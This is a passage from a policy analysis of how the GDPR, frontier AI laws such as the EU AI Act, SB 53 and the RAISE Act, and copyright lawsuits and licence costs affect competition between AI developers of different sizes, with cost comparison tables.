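Martin, of the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, and von Grafenstein concluded in a review that the GDPR has had a significant negative effect on innovation. They had expected little effect, and they reached this conclusion even though they found serious flaws in several well-known papers. They relied heavily on surveys of German companies. In every annual survey since 2020 by Bitkom, a digital industry association, at least 56% of companies have reported that the GDPR caused an innovation project to fail or stopped them from attempting one. The figure was lower in a 2019 survey by the economic research institute ZEW, in which 35% said that the law had complicated innovation.

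Companies may exaggerate when an industry association asks them about regulation, and their complaints don't show how valuable the lost projects were. Blind, Niebel and Rammer measured the loss with ZEW's data and found it was small. Up to 2020, the GDPR did not reduce innovation overall, but sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9% while sales of products new only to the company rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger companies accounted for most of this shift. The later surveys suggest the shift may have grown since 2020, but the measurements stop too early to tell.

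France's data-protection regulator, CNIL, is more favourable to the law. In *GDPR: What Economic Impact?* (2025), it argues that the costs may be lower than industry claims. It cites a study by Frey and Presidente in which the profits of technology companies in the EU fell by 2.1% and their sales did not fall. The profit figure is an average and could hide a much larger loss among small companies. CNIL accepts that large companies can comply more easily because they can spend more on it, and asks whether regulators should treat large and small companies differently.

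CNIL also argues that the GDPR cannot be both poorly enforced and very expensive in the same country. But a company may spend a lot and still not know whether it complies. Six years after the law took effect, nearly 80% of German companies had not fully implemented it, and about as many called legal uncertainty a major difficulty. CNIL enforces the GDPR in France, so it has an interest in the law's reputation, and Bitkom's members have an interest in lighter rules.

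Most of the studies measure the law's costs to companies but not its benefits to the people whose data it protects. CNIL cites an estimate that British consumers would value more control over their data at £1.1 billion a year, as well as research that links compliance to better cybersecurity. Such benefits could justify the law even if it made markets more concentrated.

The GDPR could also help entrants directly. Greater trust in unfamiliar companies would make it easier for newcomers to find customers, but Martin and von Grafenstein found only one study that tested the law's effect on trust, and its result was negative. The GDPR also gives people the right to move their data to a competing service, but few use it. The law did create a market for compliance software, in which several start-ups have reached valuations of over $1 billion. Most of the successful companies are American.

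### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

Most of the data in these studies ends by 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the typical small company in them is a website vendor, an app developer or a start-up trying to raise its first few million dollars. An entrant to frontier AI may have hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so each of the four channels should be considered separately.

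Fixed legal costs matter less to such a company. If the three imaginary developers from the earlier example faced costs like those in the GDPR surveys, the largest would pay $70 million, or 0.35% of its $20 billion budget. The middle one would pay $1.7 million, or 0.34% of its $500 million budget. The smallest would also pay $1.7 million, but this would be 3.4% of its $50 million budget, so only it would be at a clear disadvantage. AI laws impose other duties that may cost more, but GDPR-sized costs would not keep a well-funded entrant out.

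The preference for well-known vendors could carry over to AI more fully, because it depends on the customer's fears rather than the entrant's budget. A bank that sends customer records to an AI developer takes a legal risk much like that of a website that uses an advertising vendor, so it might choose OpenAI or Google over a newcomer whose model is just as good. Open-weight models partly avoid this problem, since the bank can run one on its own computers without sending records to the developer. The website studies also suggest that the preference will weaken if regulators don't enforce the rules.

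The effect of losing data on competition between AI developers could depend on where the data comes from. Companies with many users, such as OpenAI and Google, can ask those users for permission to train on their conversations, while an entrant has few users to ask. This resembles the Californian case. But developers also train on large amounts of text from public websites, and an incumbent usually has no closer relationship with the people it mentions than an entrant does. Restrictions on that text would affect both, although an incumbent might still benefit from models it had trained before the restrictions.

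Investor caution probably matters less for very large investments. Checking a start-up's legal position might cost $200,000, which is 20% of a $1 million investment but only 0.02% of a $1 billion one. Large investors still face the risk that a ruling will stop a developer from selling its product or using its data, and legal checks can't remove that risk.

The evidence on AI is limited and mostly concerns companies that use it rather than those that build frontier models. In ZEW's 2024 survey of the German information sector, 24% of companies said the GDPR had hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. Bitkom's figure was 52%. A patent study that Martin and von Grafenstein cite found that AI patenting by EU companies fell by 1.1% after 2018, but CNIL says the net effect on AI patents may be too small to distinguish from chance.

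Cao and Kretschmer, however, found that among 11 large American financial companies, those with more European business had invested more in AI five years after the GDPR took effect. They argue that the law forced these companies to organise their data, which later made AI easier to use. Eleven rich companies are a very small sample, and an old bank with scattered records would benefit more from organising its data than a new AI laboratory would.

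The way the GDPR sets fines may even help European entrants in their home market. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European visitors. They suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with little European business risks a lot for a small gain. Based on its 2025 revenue, OpenAI's maximum fine would have been $520 million. An American developer facing a fine that large has a reason to release some products late in Europe or not at all, which would leave more customers for a local company such as Mistral.

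None of the five leading developers is European, but the GDPR can explain only part of that, because Europe also has less venture capital. Over the past decade, annual venture investment has averaged 0.2% of economic output in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to Jia and colleagues. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion and the EU has had 11. Even without the GDPR, a European entrant would struggle to raise enough money for frontier development.

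## What legal work do data-protection and AI laws require of a developer?

A developer that trains a model on Europeans' personal data must justify that use under the GDPR, assess the risks, let people object and answer to a regulator. Developers of the most capable models have further duties under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act. The paperwork costs little compared with frontier research, but delays or an order to delete a model can cost much more than the paperwork. The two American laws exempt companies with little revenue from most of their duties. The EU's main threshold is based only on compute, so it can apply to an entrant that has hardly any customers.

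### The review before training

Text collected from the web contains names, opinions and biographical details, and the GDPR covers them even when they are public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how the law applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National regulators still judge developers case by case.

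A developer first needs a lawful basis for training. It cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned in a large web collection for consent, so it will usually claim a legitimate interest, which must pass a three-part test. Its purpose must be lawful, precise and real, and the EDPB gives building a chatbot as an example. The personal data must be necessary, so the claim fails if a model trained without such data would serve the purpose just as well. Finally, people's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's, which depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Neither a post being public nor a sentence in a privacy policy is enough by itself to show that they expected this use.

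If training is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the developer must also write a data protection impact assessment before training starts, describing the processing, the risks and the planned safeguards. If a high risk remains despite those safeguards, the developer has to consult its regulator, which has eight weeks to reply and can take six more. The EDPB wants regulators to check for this assessment, any advice from the company's data protection officer, the source of each training dataset and the results of tests for leaked personal data. Much of the cost of this work is fixed.

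People can object to a developer's use of their data on grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer must then stop using it unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. A developer normally has a month to respond to a deletion request. Deleting a page from a dataset is easy, but engineers have no reliable way to erase one person's details from a trained model, because what it has learned is spread across billions of parameters. Handling objections before training is therefore cheaper. The EDPB suggests leaving some time between collecting data and using it, and offering an opt-out that requires no reason. The law does not always require these measures, but they can help a developer pass the third part of the test.

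The GDPR does not apply to a finished model that is anonymous, meaning that the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with documents and tests against known attacks. A filter on a chatbot's answers may stop users from obtaining personal data, but it does not stop someone who has downloaded the model's parameters. Companies that release open-weight models, as many entrants do, therefore need more evidence that their models are anonymous.

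A regulator that finds a violation can fine the developer, suspend its use of the data or order it to delete some of the data. In serious cases, it can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model. The EDPB tells regulators to consider whether such an order is proportionate and whether retraining would solve the problem, so deletion should be rare. But deletion would harm a start-up with one model far more than a company with several.

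### Meta's year of delay

In 2024, Meta planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. The advocacy group NOYB asked regulators in 11 countries to intervene. On 14 June, Meta announced it would pause the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024). The DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for guidance in September and received its opinion on 17 December. Meta began training on 27 May 2025, 347 days after announcing the pause.

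Meta changed its plan during that time to give users clearer, earlier notice and an easier objection form, according to a statement by the DPC. It also agreed to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked (Euronews, 2025). People without an account can object too, but Meta asks them for more details and supporting documents, according to Hamburg's privacy regulator in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).

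The regulators never fined Meta, and the pause did not stop its AI research. Meta had already trained its models on public web pages and licensed data. It lost the use of one data source for almost a year, and an entrant without a social network would not have had that source. In this case, the GDPR temporarily removed an incumbent's advantage.

The DPC was tougher on X, which owned another large collection of posts. In August 2024, the DPC went to court to stop X from training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the first time a lead regulator had used such powers against AI.

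### Italy's fine on OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. In November 2024, the Garante fined the company €15 million (about $15.6 million). It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified an adequate legal basis before training the models behind ChatGPT. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

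OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. In March 2025, the court in Rome also suspended the fine, on condition that a bank or insurer guaranteed the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the wrong regulator had imposed it. A company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator, the DPC, had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland.

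The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish regulator will presumably take up the accusations, according to *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, disputes the court's reasoning on jurisdiction and argues that this reasoning opens a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT was launched. No other European regulator had issued a final decision about that period by March 2026.

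The fine equalled 0.2% of what OpenAI spent on R&D in 2024. The same fine would have taken 31% of the budget of a developer with $50 million, and a bank might have wanted cash as security for the guarantee. However, regulators can take a company's size into account. In July 2026, the Garante fined the American chatbot company Character.AI €158,000, according to the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The company's failings included being late to write an impact assessment and appoint an EU representative.

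ADVANT Nctm notes that a foreign company without a recognised base in the EU can face proceedings in several countries at once. An Irish subsidiary solves this problem, but the fixed cost of its staff and lawyers will be a greater burden for an entrant than for OpenAI. A European entrant such as Mistral already has a home regulator. The Chinese entrant DeepSeek fared worst. The Garante banned its service in Italy, and the ban was still in place when the court annulled OpenAI's fine.

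The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The changes would confirm that developing AI can count as a legitimate interest, while giving people an unconditional right to object. This would make developers' legal position more predictable, but developers would still have to weigh people's interests and process their objections. In June 2026, ADVANT Nctm treated the outcome as undecided.

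### Laws for the most capable models

Unlike the GDPR, laws on frontier models mostly use thresholds.

| Law and group covered | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP | Keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
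| EU AI Act: models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | All of the above, plus test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The same |
| California's SB 53: frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | None under the law's main penalty clause |
| California's SB 53: large frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks | $1 million per violation |
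| New York's RAISE Act: large frontier developers | The same as for California's large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours, file details with a new state office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer whose model is above the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risks if it is just as capable.

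The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If it rarely acts, developers may put less effort into compliance, as websites seem to have done when regulators were slow to enforce the GDPR.

The EU has simplified parts of the AI Act, but frontier developers gained little, because enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models started on schedule. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval of the changes in June 2026. They postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also simplify some obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The law professor Raposo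 (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident in which an AI model contributes to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A large developer must follow the safety framework it has published, but it decides how strict that framework is.

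New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The original bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for their frontier models, but lawmakers replaced this test with California's thresholds before the law took effect. A company that has already written a framework for California will therefore have little extra work to do for New York. The main exception is New York's tighter deadline for reporting incidents.

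Some politicians in Washington want to override such state laws. An attempt to ban state AI regulation through a budget bill failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to consider withholding some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a federal law that would override many state rules. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so developers have to plan for both laws unless Congress passes a statute or a court blocks them.

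### What it costs to reach a compute threshold

A threshold in FLOP can be converted to an approximate cost in dollars. An H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second in an efficient training run. At $3 an hour per chip, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $210 million.

Suppose the three imaginary developers from earlier use all their compute for research, and each uses 10% to 23% of it for final training runs, roughly the range Denain and Wu found. The table shows how large a model each could train if it put all its money for final runs into one model.

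| Yearly budget | Spending on final runs | Compute for one model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $3–8 million | 1.6–3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Only the EU's basic duties |
| $500 million | $34–79 million | 1.6–3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's systemic-risk duties |
| $20 billion | $1.3–3.2 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Above every compute threshold |

The results would be the same if chips rented for $2 an hour. They are also consistent with DeepSeek's V3, which cost just over $5 million to train. Its published size and training data imply that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The middle developer is the most interesting case because it crosses that threshold with a budget one-fortieth of the leader's.

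The thresholds also become stricter as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a FLOP fell by 30% a year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about half as much after two years. The Commission can raise the European threshold to offset this.

### Estimates of the compliance cost

Few public estimates exist of the cost of complying with these laws, and the best-known ones concern high-risk systems rather than frontier models. Researchers on a 2021 study commissioned by the European Commission listed the tasks that the planned AI Act would create, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied them by typical wages. The Centre for European Policy Studies, one of the organisations involved, put the cost of setting up a quality management system (a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product) at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it.

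The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, used these figures to calculate that one high-risk system could cost a company with €10 million in revenue up to €400,000. CEPS objected that many companies already have a quality management system and would pay much less. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models after the 2021 study, so neither figure includes them.

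The lack of estimates is a wider problem in the EU. ICLE's *A Europe Fit for the Age of Startups* quotes a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which found that EU rules burden smaller companies proportionally more but that the EU has no framework for measuring these costs. ICLE itself concludes that the AI Act's impact assessment sometimes overlooked start-ups.

*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the whole Digital Omnibus to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. The package covers cookies and data sharing as well as AI, and the EU has over 30 million businesses, so the average saving is less than €170 per business. This figure can't be used to estimate what a frontier developer spends.

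As a rough illustration, suppose that complying with all three frontier laws takes 20 specialists at $300,000 each and $4 million for outside testers and lawyers, for a total of $10 million a year. The table compares this with the published estimates and Italy's fine against OpenAI.

| Cost | Amount | Share of $20 billion | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system, CEPS's upper estimate | About $0.4 million | 0.002% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
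| One high-risk system, Center for Data Innovation | About $0.5 million | 0.0025% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Illustrative frontier safety team | $10 million | 0.05% | 2% | 20% |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI | $15.6 million | 0.08% | 3.1% | 31% |

The smallest developer would not need the $10 million team because it stays below the main thresholds. The middle one would need a smaller team because only the European duties apply to it. Even the full 2% would have little effect on whether a developer could compete, although it would be 40 times the leader's share.

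The leader's extra cost is probably lower than the table suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks and tested their models for dangerous abilities before these laws made much of that work mandatory. An entrant has to build a team for this work from nothing, although it can copy the leaders' published frameworks.

Delay could cost more than staff. If testing or a regulator's questions hold up a finished model for three months, the middle developer spends $125 million of its yearly budget while it waits. Most of this money is not wasted, because the developer can start on its next model, but it loses three months of sales. The large developer can keep selling its previous model. None of the three frontier laws requires a licence before release, so a delay this long should be unusual unless tests reveal a serious problem.

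### An entrant with compute but no revenue

A laboratory can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything, as Safe Superintelligence did within a year of being founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues. Based on the shares of spending that Denain and Wu found, a laboratory would normally need to spend $0.9 billion to $2.2 billion a year on R&D compute before its final training run reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

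California would only require such a laboratory to publish a short report when it released a model, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would not have to publish a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. New York's main duties would not apply to it. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford the $10 million team, so it has little reason to stay below the threshold. The revenue of affiliated companies counts toward the threshold, so Google could not avoid the duties by putting its research into a subsidiary with no sales.

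Exempting developers with little revenue from SB 53's detailed risk assessments helps entrants, but it makes no sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A laboratory with no revenue could use a very powerful model internally without doing those assessments.

The EU, by contrast, applies its systemic-risk duties in full even to a company with no revenue, once it offers its model in Europe. The maximum fine for such a company is €15 million. An entrant could postpone these duties by launching elsewhere first, but it would give up European customers. Keeping a model internal would also mostly avoid them.

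Thresholds exempt most small developers from the more expensive compliance work, and in the United States they also exempt well-funded entrants. Europe's compute threshold does not exempt well-funded entrants, but the cost is small compared with what they already spend on chips. The GDPR's effect on small AI developers depends more on whether regulators act than on the cost of paperwork.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

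Most AI start-ups adapt a large model from OpenAI or Meta, or connect their software to one, and never train their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally has a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A third of the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP model would cost about $7 million at the prices used above, far more than most start-ups spend on adapting a model. California's definition is less clear because it adds the compute for later changes to that of the original run. Even if it covered a small company, the lighter set of duties would apply.

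If a model contains personal data, the European Data Protection Board expects any company that deploys it, including a start-up, to assess whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. This includes checking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. A large developer can prepare one set of documents for thousands of customers, while an entrant has to produce similar documents for only a few. Even then, customers may prefer the better-known developer, as they did under the GDPR.

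High-risk uses create more legal work. A start-up that sells software for screening job applicants will need its own risk management, documentation and human oversight, even if it buys the model from someone else. The EU's postponement of these duties therefore helps companies like this much more than frontier developers. These companies will also wait longer to find out exactly what they have to do.

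### Investors look beyond today's threshold

An exemption saves a start-up money now, but its investors also consider what it will owe if it succeeds. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion expects to reach the threshold in five years and to pay $10 million a year from then on. If investors discount future costs by 30% a year, as they might for a risky company, these payments reduce its value today by about $12 million, or 1.2%, which is unlikely to stop anyone from investing.

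Legal uncertainty makes a start-up harder to value, because investors cannot easily estimate the chance that a regulator will order it to delete its only model or that a new law will lower the threshold. Attempts to override state laws add to the uncertainty, since a start-up may hire staff for rules that disappear or plan for an exemption that a federal law does not include. A large developer can keep a legal team ready for either result. Its investors also risk less from any one rule, because an adverse decision in one country would leave most of its business intact.

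## Who can afford copyright lawsuits and data licences?

Copyright law does not exempt small developers. Anyone whose books, articles, pictures or songs a developer copied for training can sue, whatever the developer's size. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in the largest settlement so far and kept growing, while Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, closed less than a year after a larger rival sued it. A small developer would also struggle to afford the licence fees that large ones have paid. But a newcomer that obtains its data lawfully from the start can avoid much of what the leaders have paid for past copying.

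### How the bill adds up

In the United States, a copyright owner who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages without proving financial loss. The law sets these at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful.

damages = number of eligible works × amount per work

The news publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). But the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, so OpenAI could argue that a whole newspaper edition is a single work. The last row of the table assumes 100 articles per edition.

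| Claim | Works | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | 482,000 | $362 million | $14.5 billion | $72.3 billion |
| News works, counted separately | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| News works, counted by edition | 108,000 | $81 million | $3.2 billion | $16.2 billion |

No court is likely to award a trillion dollars, and if the copying was lawful, the publishers get nothing. But even at the minimum rate, damages for about 67,000 works would use up the entire $50 million budget of the developer in the earlier examples, and a large web collection can easily contain that many works.

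The New York Times Company's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that its AI lawsuits cost $3.0 million in the last quarter of 2025 and $3.2 million in the same quarter of 2024. A case that cost a developer $12 million a year would take up 0.06% of a $20 billion budget, 2.4% of a $500 million budget and 24% of a $50 million budget. OpenAI probably spends more than the Times, because it faces many plaintiffs and holds most of the evidence.

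Plaintiffs can also demand internal records. In January 2026, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, Law360 reported. The Times had first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. OpenAI had to remove personal details from the logs and build a restricted system for viewing them. Another order required its in-house lawyers to disclose their messages about training datasets the company had deleted. In July 2026, the news publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

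A small developer has fewer conversations to hand over, but its engineers may have to stop other work to do so. Disclosure can also help the defendant. OpenAI's expert found only 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a licence. But he also found that Anthropic had broken the law by downloading millions of books from pirate websites. The company settled before a jury could set the damages.

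A second judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in July 2026. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to AP (2026). The settlement covers far fewer books than Anthropic took because many of the downloaded files were duplicates or had no timely American copyright registration. The payment per book is four times the legal minimum and 2% of the maximum. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected some authors' objection that the payment was too small.

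Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about three weeks of its 2026 spending on compute and infrastructure. The company had announced $13 billion of new investment days before the settlement became public in September 2025, and it released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, later that month. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not the models. It doesn't license future training, so the company still needs a lawful source of books.

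Anthropic bought and scanned about two million printed books, according to Gyges in *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy*, and Judge Alsup ruled that this was lawful. If buying and scanning a book costs $15, an entrant could obtain all 482,000 books in the settlement for about $7 million, less than 0.5% of what Anthropic paid to settle. That is 1.4% of a $500 million budget and 14% of a $50 million one. The case therefore imposed a large cost on one incumbent and gave later developers a much cheaper way to get the same data. But Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges, who could still decide that training on purchased books requires a licence.

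### How a lawsuit closed Ross

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court judgments. Ross asked for a licence to use content from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, but Thomson Reuters refused because the two companies were rivals. A contractor then wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment.

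Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in May 2020. Ross closed in January 2021, before any court had decided whether it had broken the law, and blamed the lawsuit for its failure to raise new money. On 29 September 2026, a three-judge appeal panel held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes did not qualify as fair use. Anthropic's settlement covers more than 200 times as many works. Ross's survival depended less on the number of works than on raising its next round of funding.

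Thomson Reuters used the same headnotes to train its own AI search product. Copyright can therefore let an incumbent use its own data and refuse to license it to a competitor at any price. Ross is the clearest example of an entrant harmed by a lawsuit, although it built a specialised search tool and would not have become a frontier developer.

The ruling's importance for chatbots is less clear. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) reads it as a warning to frontier developers. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for weakening fair use. But Ross advertised itself as a substitute for Westlaw, and its system only retrieved existing text. A general chatbot competes less directly with most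 of the works it was trained on, so the ruling is a greater threat to start-ups that build AI for a single profession.

### Courts still disagree about training

The most important pending case combines the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft with about a dozen others. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide the fair-use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November 2026. He had not ruled by mid-November.

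OpenAI relies on Alsup's ruling and on *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which another Californian judge ruled for Meta in 2025. The Times replies that the writers who sued in those cases did not show that the models' output competed with their books, whereas ChatGPT's answers can replace its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Stein agreed, licence costs would grow with the number of answers a developer serves, so companies with many customers would pay the most.

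European courts have reached different results. In November 2025, the High Court in London mostly rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, a British start-up that makes image generators. Getty had dropped its main complaint, about training, during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. The judge ruled that the model itself was not an illegal copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over images that reproduced its watermark, but the judge later allowed it to appeal the ruling on copying. Although Stability mostly won, it needed lawyers for almost three years. Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, said in 2025 that his company was spending millions of dollars on the case, which few photographers could afford.

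A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich decided against OpenAI in a case about nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the songs' lyrics. The court held that lyrics memorised by a model are themselves copies. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement and pay damages, and refused to give it six months to adjust. The judgment was open to appeal.

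If other courts follow the Munich court, developers of open-weight models will have the same difficulty as under the GDPR, because they can't filter the answers of a model someone has downloaded. Each download might also count as distributing a copy of the lyrics, so this reasoning could harm entrants that release such models more than it harms OpenAI.

### What licences cost

Developers and publishers rarely disclose their contracts, but press reports and company statements give some prices. The table compares the yearly payments with the three imaginary budgets.

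| Deal | Price per year | Share of $20 billion | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | About $50 million | 0.25% | 10% | 100% |
| Google and Reddit, 2024 | About $60 million | 0.3% | 12% | 120% |
| OpenAI and Dotdash Meredith, 2024 | At least $16 million | 0.08% | 3.2% | 32% |
| Amazon and the New York Times, 2025 | $20–25 million | 0.1% | 4–5% | 40–50% |
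| All four | About $150 million | 0.75% | 30% | 3 times the budget |

Book licences can cost more. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors a deal, reportedly with Microsoft, paying $5,000 per book for three years of use, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, licensing the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost $2.4 billion.

Very large buyers paid these prices, and a small developer might pay less. Selling the same articles again costs a publisher almost nothing, so it could accept $500,000 from a start-up that would never pay $50 million. Some of the deals also include the right to show current news in a chatbot's answers, and a developer that only wants old articles for training should pay less. But negotiation is still expensive. A start-up that needed agreements with 200 publishers and spent $20,000 on lawyers for each would spend $4 million before it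 received any data.

### Do licences protect the incumbents?

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the New York Times copyright case against OpenAI, argues that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees, so a ruling against fair use could leave them with an oligopoly. It adds that old media companies would receive most of the money because they own so much text. The brief is only advisory, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The department does not estimate the fees, and in a footnote it takes no position on whether paid licensing would be feasible. The government also wants American developers to stay ahead of foreign ones, which gives it another reason to support OpenAI.

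OpenAI's supporters also include Engine Advocacy, which lobbies for start-ups, and the AI video company Runway, according to Hendrix. If licences mainly hurt incumbents, start-ups would have a reason to support the publishers. The investment firm Khosla Ventures also backed OpenAI, but its support is weaker evidence because it was an early OpenAI investor. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the publishers, so opponents of concentrated markets disagree about which result would promote competition.

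Plaintiffs have mostly not sued incumbents first. This contradicts part of the opposing argument, which is that plaintiffs go after incumbents first, and for the most money, because incumbents can pay. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and artists and Getty sued Stability AI in early 2023, months before groups of authors sued OpenAI and Meta. Later defendants include the Canadian developer Cohere and the Chinese entrant MiniMax. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) supports the defendants in a suit over models from MosaicML, a start-up that the software company Databricks bought in 2023.

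Anthropic has paid the largest known sum over copyright, and the largest pending claims are against OpenAI and Microsoft. But smaller companies can also face large claims. News publishers sued Cohere in 2025 over about 4,000 works and asked for up to $150,000 for each, or up to about $600 million in total. The lawsuit did not stop Cohere from raising $500 million from investors that summer.

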